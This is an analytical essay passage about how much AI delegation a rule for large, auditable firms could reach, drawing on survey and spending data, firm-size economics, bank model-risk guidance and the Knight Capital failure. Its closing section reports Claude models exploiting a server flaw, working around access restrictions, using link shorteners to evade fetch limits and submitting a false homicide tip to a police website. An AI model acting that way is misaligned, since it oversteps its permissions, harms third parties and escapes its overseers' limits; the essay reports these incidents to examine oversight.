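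These figures give a rough idea of how much AI use a rule for large firms could reach. If the largest firms have 56.2% of jobs and 37% of those firms use AI, about 21% of employees work at a large firm that uses AI. That is about two thirds of the 32% of employees who work at any firm that uses AI. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the very largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

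But a large firm is more likely than a small one to answer yes to the Census question simply because it has more employees. Suppose every employee has a 1% chance of using AI in a way the firm would report. A firm with four employees then has about a 4% chance of answering yes, and a firm with 250 has a 92% chance, even though AI does the same share of the work at both. The actual gap is much smaller, with 37% of large firms answering yes and a little under 20% of small ones. Allen finds that the smallest firms use AI more than their size would suggest.

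Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms that said yes used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Firms seldom used it in production, distribution or sourcing. Two thirds of the firms used it only to help people with their tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported job cuts related to AI.

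Employees also use AI that their firm hasn't adopted. Employees used AI for work in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function. This matters for the hopeful view because a company can't show an inspector records of AI use it doesn't know about. If a bank clerk pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot at home and sends back the chatbot's answer, the delegation has happened inside a large, auditable organization but probably left no record there. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys, since most executives now say their firms use AI.

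The surveys differ a great deal, as these figures from around the end of 2025 show.

| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses of all sizes (Census Bureau) | Firms that use AI in a business function | 18% |
| The same businesses | Employees who work at such firms | 32% |
| Individuals | Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Executives (Atlanta Federal Reserve) | Employees who work at firms that use AI | 78% |

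Allen thinks the largest source of disagreement is probably that the surveys sample and count different things. The Census Bureau's 18% counts every firm equally, while the executives' 78% weights firms by number of employees. But when Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census answers by employment, they got only 32%, so this weighting explains less than a quarter of the gap. Much of the rest may come from how people understand the question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and some firms may still think only substantial use counts. Executives may also feel pressure to report that their firm is keeping up.

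Executives who say their firms use AI may use it very little themselves. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all.

The Census survey leaves out farms and businesses without employees, and most small businesses have no employees. It also leaves out households, so it can't show whether many small delegations add up to more than the large ones. Only about 10% of the businesses surveyed over the winter answered, which came to roughly 117,000 responses. If firms that use AI were more or less willing to answer than others, the results would be biased, and the large number of responses wouldn't correct this.

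### Who spends the most

Payment records can show how much a business uses AI, not just whether it does. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes an index of its customers' AI spending. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) estimates that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's business revenue. He describes this group as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Ramp can observe only its own customers' payments, so the 80% is presumably a share of what those customers pay the two companies.

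In October 2026, firms in the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm spent $16.32. A ten-person startup spending $10,200 per employee would pay as much for AI as a 6,250-person company spending $16.32. This supports the idea that a small actor can use as much AI as a large one, but it doesn't show that the startup has as much influence over other people.

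According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the company ranks firms by AI spending per employee, not by size or total spending. So the top 1% could include large firms too. Ramp's index uses payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, so this group probably contains several hundred firms. The group's spending is volatile. Its median was only about $7,200 in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

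Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. In October, 56.8% of them paid for AI, while about 20% of businesses in the Census survey used it, paid or free. Startups are probably more likely than old manufacturers to choose a young payment company, and a large bank has little reason to pay its suppliers through one. So there may be few big banks among Ramp's top spenders partly because few big banks are Ramp customers. Companies can also buy AI as part of a larger cloud bill, which could make the spending harder to identify.

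Two other sources suggest that the pattern isn't only a quirk of Ramp's sample. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities, using a different index, also described a split between a few technology-heavy firms that buy the most advanced AI and the rest of the economy. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus showing that half of the Fortune 500 paid Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that these customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

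That small percentage can still be a lot of money. A corporation with $5 billion in quarterly expenses could spend almost $5 million a quarter on Anthropic's models and stay below 0.1%. The ten-person startup would spend about $306,000. So large corporations may well be bigger customers in total, even though AI plays a much smaller part in their work.

Spending is also a poor guide to how much a decision matters. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Programming uses many tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average.

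A bank could have an AI model make all of its lending decisions and hardly appear in the spending data. Suppose the model used 20,000 tokens to read and decide on each loan application. At the average of about $0.68 per million tokens that Ramp's customers paid in September, each decision would cost 1.4 cents, and a million would cost $13,600. That is only a third more than a firm in Ramp's top 1% typically spends on AI per employee in a month.

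Customer service's share of the AI spending that Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks companies may be using models for customer service chatbots, which can often run on cheaper models. Some of these chatbots may decide whether to refund a customer, so this increase may matter more for delegation than a similar increase in spending on programming.

### Models that leave no payment

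In September, Ramp reported that 3.6% of businesses on its platform paid for services that offer open-weight models, or 6.4% of those that paid for any AI. These services route a customer's request to one of many models, including closed ones, so Ramp thinks the share of businesses using open-weight models is probably lower.

The use of open models could also be higher than 3.6%, because a business that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers doesn't pay anybody for the model. Ramp might record the purchase of a powerful computer, but it couldn't tell that the business used it to screen job applicants. If the business rented a server instead, its payment would look like an ordinary cloud bill. The 3.6% mostly shows that few of Ramp's customers reach open models through this type of service, and total use could be higher or lower.

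Price gives most businesses little reason to run their own models. Roytburg reports that OpenAI cut the price of one of its cheaper models by 80%, to less than some Chinese open-weight models cost. But payment data would be most likely to miss a firm that runs its own model to avoid being watched.

### The customers behind a large customer

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. According to McEachran's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), two unnamed customers each accounted for 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers together accounted for about 25%, and none accounted for more than 10%.

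These figures don't show that a handful of giant organizations make most of the delegations, because a large customer may just be passing on the requests of many small ones. 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, a Chinese article, repeats a report by The Information that some investors guessed Anthropic's two largest customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, tools that help programmers write code. Nobody has confirmed the guess, but it shows how a customer list can mislead. A freelance programmer and a programmer at a bank could both use Cursor, and Anthropic's accounts would record the payments for their requests as revenue from one customer.

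Cursor and GitHub Copilot also offer models from several AI companies. If such a tool changed its default model, the agents of many thousands of programmers could behave differently without the programmers or their employers deciding anything. That fits the view that intermediaries are what matters, although people usually think of model providers and banks as the intermediaries, rather than coding tools.

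Cloud companies pass on even more. Customers who bought Anthropic's models through cloud marketplaces accounted for about 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run these marketplaces, but Anthropic seems to count each business that buys through them as a separate customer. If it counted the three cloud companies as the customers instead, at least one would account for 16% or more of revenue, and no single customer accounted for over 10%. A cloud company could still be one of the five largest customers if it builds Claude into its own products, as Microsoft does with GitHub Copilot.

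This makes the clouds more useful to a regulator than the list of top customers. Rules for the three marketplaces would reach almost half of Anthropic's sales, whether the buyer was a hospital or a two-person startup. The clouds wouldn't be neutral enforcers, though, because Google and Amazon earn more when customers delegate more. Both own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

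The prospectus also gives some idea of what a provider can detect. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts believe that many of them were sending its models enormous numbers of queries to train their own. Anthropic evidently detected enough of the violations to estimate how much revenue came from these customers, but it had already been paid for the use.

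According to 极客公园's report on Anthropic's prospectus, about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage charges and the remaining 20% from subscriptions. Subscriptions include plans for companies, so individuals supplied less than a fifth of revenue. That small share may reflect prices more than delegation, since someone who lets a free AI agent choose all her groceries brings in no revenue.

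### Whether use is delegation

A programmer who asks a model to explain an error and then fixes it herself has used AI but delegated very little. If she tells an agent to fix the error and install the new version while she sleeps, she has delegated several decisions. Survey answers and invoices can look the same in both cases.

Kharazian and his colleague Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, tried to separate the two by looking at weekends. They reasoned that autonomous agents would work around the clock, while people mostly work from Monday to Friday. Agents working at a constant pace would use a seventh of their tokens, about 14.3%, on Sundays. But Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. Kharazian and Stevens conclude that employees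 still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

A reader who commented on Kharazian's post objected that work for agents also arrives on weekdays. Suppose a software company lets an agent answer every customer's question with no human involved. If most customers write from their offices, the agent will do most of its work from Monday to Friday, and the weekend test would count it as supervised. The test works better for tasks that can wait in a queue, such as rewriting old software, because an autonomous agent could continue with them on Sunday.

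A falling share also doesn't mean that autonomous use is shrinking. Suppose agents that run around the clock use 14.3% of their weekly tokens on Sundays, and people at work use 5% of theirs. Agents would then account for about 52% of all tokens if Sunday's overall share were 9.8%, and 14% if it were 6.3%. Even with that fall in their share, the agents' total use would have grown if businesses' token use had grown to more than 3.7 times its earlier level. The 5% is invented, but growth on that scale is plausible. Anthropic's revenue was almost 15 times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

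The test also measures only when people start a task, and they may then delegate much of it. Anthropic's 2026 report on how people use Claude found, as Ramp did, that work-related use follows the working week. The report also covered Claude Code, a coding agent that some people use for other tasks too. When people produced a blog post or article in Anthropic's chat and office products, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session contained a single human prompt. Both kinds of user might have been working during business hours, but the Claude Code user left almost every choice about the article to the model.

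Anthropic also had a model rate how much autonomy Claude had in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Conversations in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more within the same kinds of task, and the rest because they asked for different things. Claude Code sessions more often use Anthropic's strongest models, which could explain part of the gap, but a difference of 0.26 points remained among conversations that used its mid-priced Sonnet models.

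In the chat and office products, the kinds of output that left most to Claude's judgment also tended to use the most tokens (correlation 0.68). Spending is therefore some indication of how much judgment people hand over, but not of the consequences. Rejecting a loan, for example, may require one choice and very few tokens, far fewer of both than building a game.

The commenter on Kharazian's post also suggested that the question could be settled by recording, for a sample of sessions, who started each one and who acted on the result. Model providers could identify who started the sessions for many of their customers, but the customer would often have to report who acted on the result. A provider can see that its model recommended rejecting an applicant, but not whether a manager read the application before agreeing.

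Another reader wrote that AT&T has almost 500 automated AI workflows, all of which began under human oversight and gain autonomy only when their accuracy reaches the mid-to-high 90s. If that is right, human supervision of each workflow in large companies may be temporary. A survey at any one time would show people supervising most of the workflows, even if the company planned to stop supervising many of them.

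### How much a rule for large firms could cover

Coverage depends on how much firms delegate as well as on how much they produce. Small firms produce 43.5% of business output if the Small Business Administration's 2014 figure still holds. If large firms delegate k times as much as small ones for every dollar of output, small firms' share of delegation is

0.435 / (0.435 + 0.565k).

If k is 2, for example, large firms' 56.5% of output counts double, and small firms account for 0.435 / 1.565, or about 28%, of business delegation. A rule for large firms could then cover at most 72% of it.

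| Large firms' delegation per dollar of output | Small firms' share of delegation | Most a rule for large firms could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much as small firms' | 61% | 39% |
| The same | 43.5% | 56.5% |
| Twice as much | 28% | 72% |
| Five times as much | 13% | 87% |

In the Census figures, the largest firms are roughly twice as likely to use AI as the smallest, which fits a ratio of about two if every firm that uses AI delegates to the same extent. That is a big assumption, because the ratio could be higher if large firms use AI in more of their departments, or lower if AI matters more to the small firms that adopt it. The size cutoffs also differ, since the 43.5% covers firms with fewer than 500 employees and the Census Bureau's largest group starts at 250.

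The calculation also assumes that all small firms delegate at the same rate, which Ramp's data gives good reason to doubt. Suppose large firms delegate twice as much per dollar of output as ordinary small firms, and startups that rely heavily on AI delegate 50 times as much. If those startups produced just 1% of the economy's output, small firms' share of delegation would rise from 28% to 45%, and a rule for large firms could cover no more than 55%. The figure of 50 is a guess, but it is much smaller than the 625-fold gap in AI spending per employee between Ramp's top 1% and its median firm. Much of that spending pays for writing software, so the startups would matter this much only if the work they delegated was as important, dollar for dollar, as the decisions large firms delegate.

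## Whether AI will make organizations larger or smaller

Figures on business AI use describe firms at their present sizes, but economic theory is consistent with AI making firms either smaller or larger. If AI breaks large firms into many small ones, a rule for large organizations will cover less delegation every year, even if nobody tries to avoid it. The rule will cover more if large firms instead use AI to do work they now buy from others.

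### The cost of using a market

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist. A furniture maker could in principle employ nobody and buy all the sawing, sanding and bookkeeping from independent people. Coase answered that buying has its own costs, because someone has to find out the going prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Employing a person replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits.

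Organizing work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. An owner who directs more work makes more mistakes in assigning people and money, particularly when the work is varied or spread over many places. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task inside costs as much as buying it on the market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organize it.

Suppose the furniture maker spends $1 on organizing its first task, $2 on the second, $3 on the third and so on, while finding and contracting an outside supplier costs $100 per task. These are the costs of arranging the work, not of doing it. The furniture maker will keep 100 tasks in-house and buy the rest. AI then lowers both costs.

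| Effect of AI | Organizing task number n inside | Buying a task outside | Tasks kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 × n | $100 | 100 |
| Inside cost falls by half, outside cost by a fifth | $0.50 × n | $80 | 160 |
| Inside cost falls by a fifth, outside cost by half | $0.80 × n | $50 | 62 |
| Both fall by half | $0.50 × n | $50 | 100 |

A firm's size depends only on the ratio between the cost of coordinating work internally and the cost of contracting for it on the market. If AI reduced both costs by the same proportion, even to almost zero, the firm would stay the same size.

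Coase made the same point about the telephone. He expected it to make firms larger, because it helped owners direct distant work, but he added in a footnote that it would make them smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organizing work within firms. The largest American corporations' share of assets and sales rose over the following decades. Very large firms also become more common as countries develop, according to a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026). Cheap communication may not have caused either trend, but it clearly didn't prevent them.

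AI agents might do more for markets than the telephone did, because they can negotiate as well as carry the conversation. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents may be able to do the work of using a market (learning prices, agreeing terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them) at very low cost. They expect considerable changes in what firms make themselves and what they buy. Agents should spread first where people already pay human go-betweens, as in recruitment and real estate. One agent could collect quotes from many suppliers at once and then follow up on the job it booked.

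The same economists warn that agents may make markets harder to use by congesting them and by leading sellers to obscure their prices. If asking for a quote is free, a plumber could receive thousands of requests from agents that have no intention of hiring him. Shahidi and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and don't measure firm sizes. One of them works for Amazon, though he writes in his own name.

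*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) predicts that firms will shrink in fields where knowledge changes quickly, because a specialist can spread the expense of keeping up over many clients. If 50 specialist suppliers all have to work with one another, they may need a separate connection for every pair, or 1,225 in all, but they need only 50 if each connects to a shared standard. AI agents could make such standards practical by translating between systems that label the same information differently.

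Klein and Wieczorek's prediction depends on the cost of checking the work. For it to hold, a job that passes through ten suppliers must cost less than ten times as much to check as a job done by one. Companies that tried a similar approach with their software, splitting it into independent services, often found that new coordination costs offset the benefits. Klein and Wieczorek also have a commercial interest in the idea, because they founded a company that builds infrastructure for business agents.

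They expect several exceptions, which are more useful than the main prediction for judging the hopeful view. Finance and health care have heavy compliance costs, and manufacturing and infrastructure need a lot of capital, so firms in these industries would probably stay large. Model providers and cloud companies might grow even as their customers split into smaller firms. That economy would still have large intermediaries, and large banks and power companies for regulators to watch, but much of its office work would move to small firms.

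Nobody has measured which of Coase's two costs is falling faster, the cost of buying from outside or the cost of organizing work inside the firm. Firms' current use of AI slightly suggests that it is the cost of organizing work inside. In last winter's Census survey, firms seldom used AI for sourcing, where it would most directly lower the cost of buying. Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and when a company's programmers build a tool it would once have bought, the company moves that work inside. But agents that can shop and pay on their own are very new, so the cost of buying may have further to fall.

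### How many workers one manager can supervise

Coase's account leaves open why organizing gets harder as a firm grows. One answer is that managers have limited talent and time. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Lucas (1978) derived firm sizes from differences in managerial talent. In his model, a firm is one manager together with the workers and capital she controls, and better managers run larger firms. A manager's span of control is the number of people she directs.

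The economist Luis Garicano later explained managers' use of time with a model of "knowledge hierarchies", in which workers deal with ordinary problems and pass only the ones they can't solve up to managers. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, added AI to a model of this kind. A person's knowledge, z, is the share of problems she can solve. Each worker takes on one problem and asks the manager for help if stuck, which takes up a fraction h of the manager's time. A worker gets stuck with probability 1 − z, so one manager has time for

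n = 1 / [h(1 − z)]

workers. If h is 0.5, she can supervise four workers who each solve half of their problems, or eight who solve three quarters. Workers who know more need less help, so they work in larger teams.

In this model, AI can do whatever a person with a certain level of knowledge could do, and firms can rent as many copies as they like, as workers or as managers. Ide and Talamàs calculated what would happen in a population of 100 million people whose knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, again with h at 0.5. They measured a firm's size by its output, which equals the number of workers multiplied by the manager's knowledge.

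| Share of problems AI can solve | Output of the largest firm | Firms with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.5 | 23.6 million |
| 50% | 4 | 41.7 million |
| 80% | 10 | 30.3 million |

Without AI, everyone who can solve less than about 76% of problems is a worker. An AI system that solves 50% competes with workers. It displaces the best workers, who needed so little help that one manager could lead eight or nine of them. Most of them then manage small firms. An AI system that solves 80% competes with the weakest managers instead. These managers become workers who rarely need help, and the best managers can lead larger teams. The number of firms rises in both cases.

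In both AI cases, the largest firm has only one human. AI workers go to the most knowledgeable managers, so the top manager supervises four copies of the weaker system or ten of the stronger one. If an AI system solved 99% of problems, she could supervise 200 copies. Her firm could then produce more than 20 times as much as the largest firm did before AI, with one human instead of nine or ten.

The same AI system could make firms smaller in some countries and larger in others. Becoming a manager takes more knowledge in countries where people are better educated or have better communication technology. The system might therefore compete with workers in a rich country, making firms smaller, but with managers in a poor country, making firms larger.

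Restrictions on AI would affect firm size too. In another version of the model, AI is allowed only to advise people, not to work on problems by itself. One-person firms with AI workers then disappear. The economy produces less than it would if AI could work alone, but the least knowledgeable people earn more. A government that limited delegation to keep humans in control could therefore end up with firms that employ more people.

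The model is much simpler than a real economy, with perfect competition, no fixed costs and at most two layers in each firm, so it can't predict whether a bank with 50,000 employees will keep them. It is more useful for showing that AI's effect on firm size can reverse as AI improves. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of job advertisements after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which found fewer openings for entry-level office workers and more for executives. That fits the model's prediction that firms shrink when AI performs at the level of a worker. AI systems have improved greatly since then, and if they now compete with managers, the same theory predicts larger firms.

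*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) found a similar reversal in a different model. As AI takes over more of the workers' tasks, the number of workers per manager can first fall and then rise. Under some conditions, the hierarchy collapses into a single layer of fully knowledgeable workers. Early changes in firm size may therefore not reliably predict later ones.

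### Growth at firms that invested in AI

The best evidence from real firms mostly predates chatbots. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) measured a firm's investment in AI by how many of its employees had AI skills. It used job advertisements to identify these skills, scoring a skill highly if many of the jobs that required it also mentioned a core field such as machine learning or computer vision. It then looked for the skills in résumés, which covered 64% of American employees and 3.8 million firms as of 2018, according to *AI, Firms, and Workers* (Fedyk, 2024).

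Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI had faster growth in sales and employment, mainly because they developed more new products. The growth might have caused the investment, since a growing firm can afford more specialists. However, the results held up when the economists used firms' exposure to universities that supplied AI graduates, which should affect how easily a firm can hire specialists but not how well its products sell. The growth was mostly among larger firms, and industries with more AI investment tended to become more concentrated.

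This supports the hopeful view, though perhaps less than it would have in 2018. A firm that wanted AI then often had to hire people to build it and find data to train it on, and large firms had more money and data. A hairdresser can now rent a far better model for $20 a month, so large firms have lost some of that advantage. The firms in the study also hired more staff as they grew, but firms that use agents for the additional work may not.

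Newer evidence is less favorable to large firms. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, identified when firms installed AI products, a measure that covers AI they bought as well as AI they built. Firms that adopted AI later filed more patents than those that didn't, and other inventors cited these patents more often. The gains were not concentrated among larger or high-tech firms, and they were stronger at firms with a narrower range of business. But a firm that files more patents may not gain market share. For example, AI could help a small firm invent something valuable, and a large firm could then grow by buying the small one.

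### Companies with almost no staff

If AI lets people do without employees, businesses with no employees should become more important. Most American small businesses already have none, but a count taken at one time can't show whether AI has added to their number. The count also includes both people with a modest sideline and anyone who runs a large business with AI agents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *What's New with Small Business?* (2026) lists 1.3 million openings of business establishments and 1.2 million closings, but not how many of the new establishments rely on AI.

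By one of its figures, small firms created about 60% of net new jobs between 1995 and 2024, but they have only 45.9% of private jobs. Small firms can create most new jobs for decades without increasing their share of the total because successful firms stop being small. When a firm grows from 400 employees to 600, roughly the first hundred new jobs count as small-business growth, and then all 600 jobs move into the large category.

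Businesses that replace their employees with AI may also disappear from the data. If the owner of a ten-person advertising agency dismissed everyone and ran it with AI agents, the Census Bureau's survey of AI use would no longer count the agency, because the survey excludes businesses without employees.

Stories about one-person companies with enormous revenue are hard to verify. Private American companies generally don't have to publish accounts, so the figures tend to come from founders and investors, who benefit from large ones. "Annual revenue" may be one good month multiplied by twelve. Audited accounts or a tax return would establish how much a company sold, and payroll records would show whether it had only one employee, but none of these would show how much of the work freelancers did.

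Even when a company's revenue is reported accurately, revenue per employee can exaggerate what one person does. A woman who sells $50 million of furniture a year from her apartment might pay $45 million to factories, shippers and advertising platforms, and $3 million to freelance designers and customer service staff. Her company would have $50 million in revenue per employee but add only $2 million to the economy's output. In Coase's terms, it would be a tiny firm that buys nearly everything on the market. If her AI agents choose the factories and set the prices, she has delegated decisions that affect many people, but several larger companies still handle the goods and the money.

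### Losing staff while gaining reach

Coase measured a firm's size by the transactions it organizes, Ide and Talamàs measured it by output, and many regulations use the number of employees. With AI, a firm can shrink by one measure while it grows by another.

In the case where the cost of organizing work fell fastest, the furniture maker in the earlier example kept 100 tasks in-house before AI and 160 afterwards. Suppose each task originally took one employee, and AI now does four tasks in five. The firm directs 60% more work, but its staff falls from 100 to 32. A rule for firms with at least 50 employees would stop applying to it after it delegated most of its work to AI.

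This hardly matters for the biggest organizations. A bank with 50,000 employees could dismiss 95% of them and still have 2,500, far above the usual cutoff of 500. Medium-sized firms are much more likely to fall below that cutoff, and new firms may never reach it. An insurer founded today could perhaps serve a whole country with 80 people, whereas its older rivals needed thousands, and it would have no layoffs to draw attention.

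A large firm can also keep its customers but let another company make decisions about them. If a bank closes its loan department and buys credit decisions from a ten-person company, it lends as much as before, but the small company now runs the model that assesses its borrowers. Taxes and regulations can affect whether firms do work themselves or buy it from others. Coase noticed that a sales tax makes firms larger, because it applies to exchanges between firms but not to the same work done within one. A rule that covered only the decisions large organizations make internally would instead give them a reason to buy those decisions from someone else.

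## Whether being auditable means that delegation is seen and limited

Even where a rule covers the organizations that delegate the most, an outsider's right to inspect them doesn't by itself limit what they delegate. Inspection limits delegation only if the organization records what it delegates, someone competent reads the record, a rule forbids the delegation, and someone with enough power stops it. If any of these steps fails, a large bank can delegate as freely as a person at home with an open-weight model.

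A process with several fairly reliable steps can still be unreliable. Suppose large firms record 80% of the delegations that society would want to stop, competent people read 80% of those records, rules forbid 80% of what they find, and authorities act on 80% of the violations. Then 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the unwanted delegations would end. If large firms account for 72% of business delegation, as in one of the earlier estimates, a rule covering them would end about 30% of unwanted delegations across all businesses. If each step worked 90% of the time, the rule would end about 47%. These percentages are invented, and they leave out deterrence, since a bank that expects an inspection may never try what the rule forbids.

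### How a bank checks a model

Banks are probably the best case for the hopeful view, because they have checked their models under official guidance for many years. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes these checks. It defines a "model" as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. One example is a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default.

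Suppose a bank builds such a model for car loans. It adds the model to an inventory of all the models it is developing or using, with enough detail for others to understand the risks. Before anyone relies on the model, validators examine its assumptions and data and test it on loans that its developers didn't use. Later they compare its predictions with what borrowers did. If the model predicted that 2% would default and 5% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. In urgent cases the bank can start using a model before the validators have finished, but it should then limit the model's use or watch it more closely.

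Validators need expertise, independence from the developers and enough standing in the bank to force changes. Regulators call this "effective challenge". Internal auditors then check whether the validators did their job properly, usually without repeating the tests. Examiners from the bank's supervisor can ask for the inventory, the validation reports and the audit findings.

This system might well have caught a program like Cigna's for denying claims. A validator could have taken a sample of the denials, asked doctors to read the full files, and counted how often they disagreed with the decision. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each case, which would have been hard to defend to an internal auditor.

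### What the American guidance leaves out

US bank regulators' current guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued it on April 17, 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin announcing the change, explains that the agencies excluded these systems because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

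The guidance therefore leaves out two important kinds of delegation. An agent that negotiates with borrowers is too new to be covered, and a program that compares each application with a list, much as Cigna's program compared diagnoses, is probably too simple. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They say they won't criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

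Banks still have to manage the risks of the AI systems that the guidance excludes because, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, these systems fall under the general expectations for risk management at any bank. But those expectations don't give an examiner a list of systems to start from. The consultancy KPMG advises banks that the narrower definition of a model allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", which means taking systems off the list. A bank that did this could lose track of some of the work it has delegated to AI, in addition to missing the AI that employees use without telling it.

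Supervisors can ask questions even without specific guidance. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve and two other top American regulators have been asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including, according to its sources, whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks by number, now have a set of questions about AI that their examiners may use.

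Federal policy could still change. In April the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate agents.

Examiners who find a problem also need to be able to act on it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. Even without such policies, supervisors can be slow to act, as they were with Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023.

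### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On August 1, 2012, its software made millions of trades that nobody intended. The SEC described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran this software but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When trading opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function, which no longer detected when an order had been filled and so kept sending more orders.

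The software was supposed to handle 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, which left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of some companies' shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others'. Knight lost more than $460 million. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working.

An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers like Knight to have controls that would block erroneous orders. Knight also had a record of the fault before it lost any money. That morning, before the market opened, its systems sent employees 97 emails containing an error message that named the old function. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, employees didn't generally read them, and no one competent read them in time.

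The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the agency's first penalty under that rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the error had already cost the firm, so a bigger one probably wouldn't have made Knight much more careful. Investigators could reconstruct the failure in detail because Knight and the exchanges kept good records, but a review like that takes weeks, which is too slow to prevent a loss that happens in 45 minutes. At this speed, the limit on delegation has to be built into the software, like the automatic pause that helped end the 2010 flash crash.

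### Too many records to read

AI agents produce far more records than Knight's 97 emails. Anthropic took weeks or months to find some serious incidents involving its agents, though it might be expected to read their records better than most companies because it built the agents and employs specialists who study their behavior.

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions its Claude models had taken on real websites during testing and internal use. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact.

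On July 18, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. No detective had seen it, which was lucky, but it also meant that the police couldn't have warned Anthropic.

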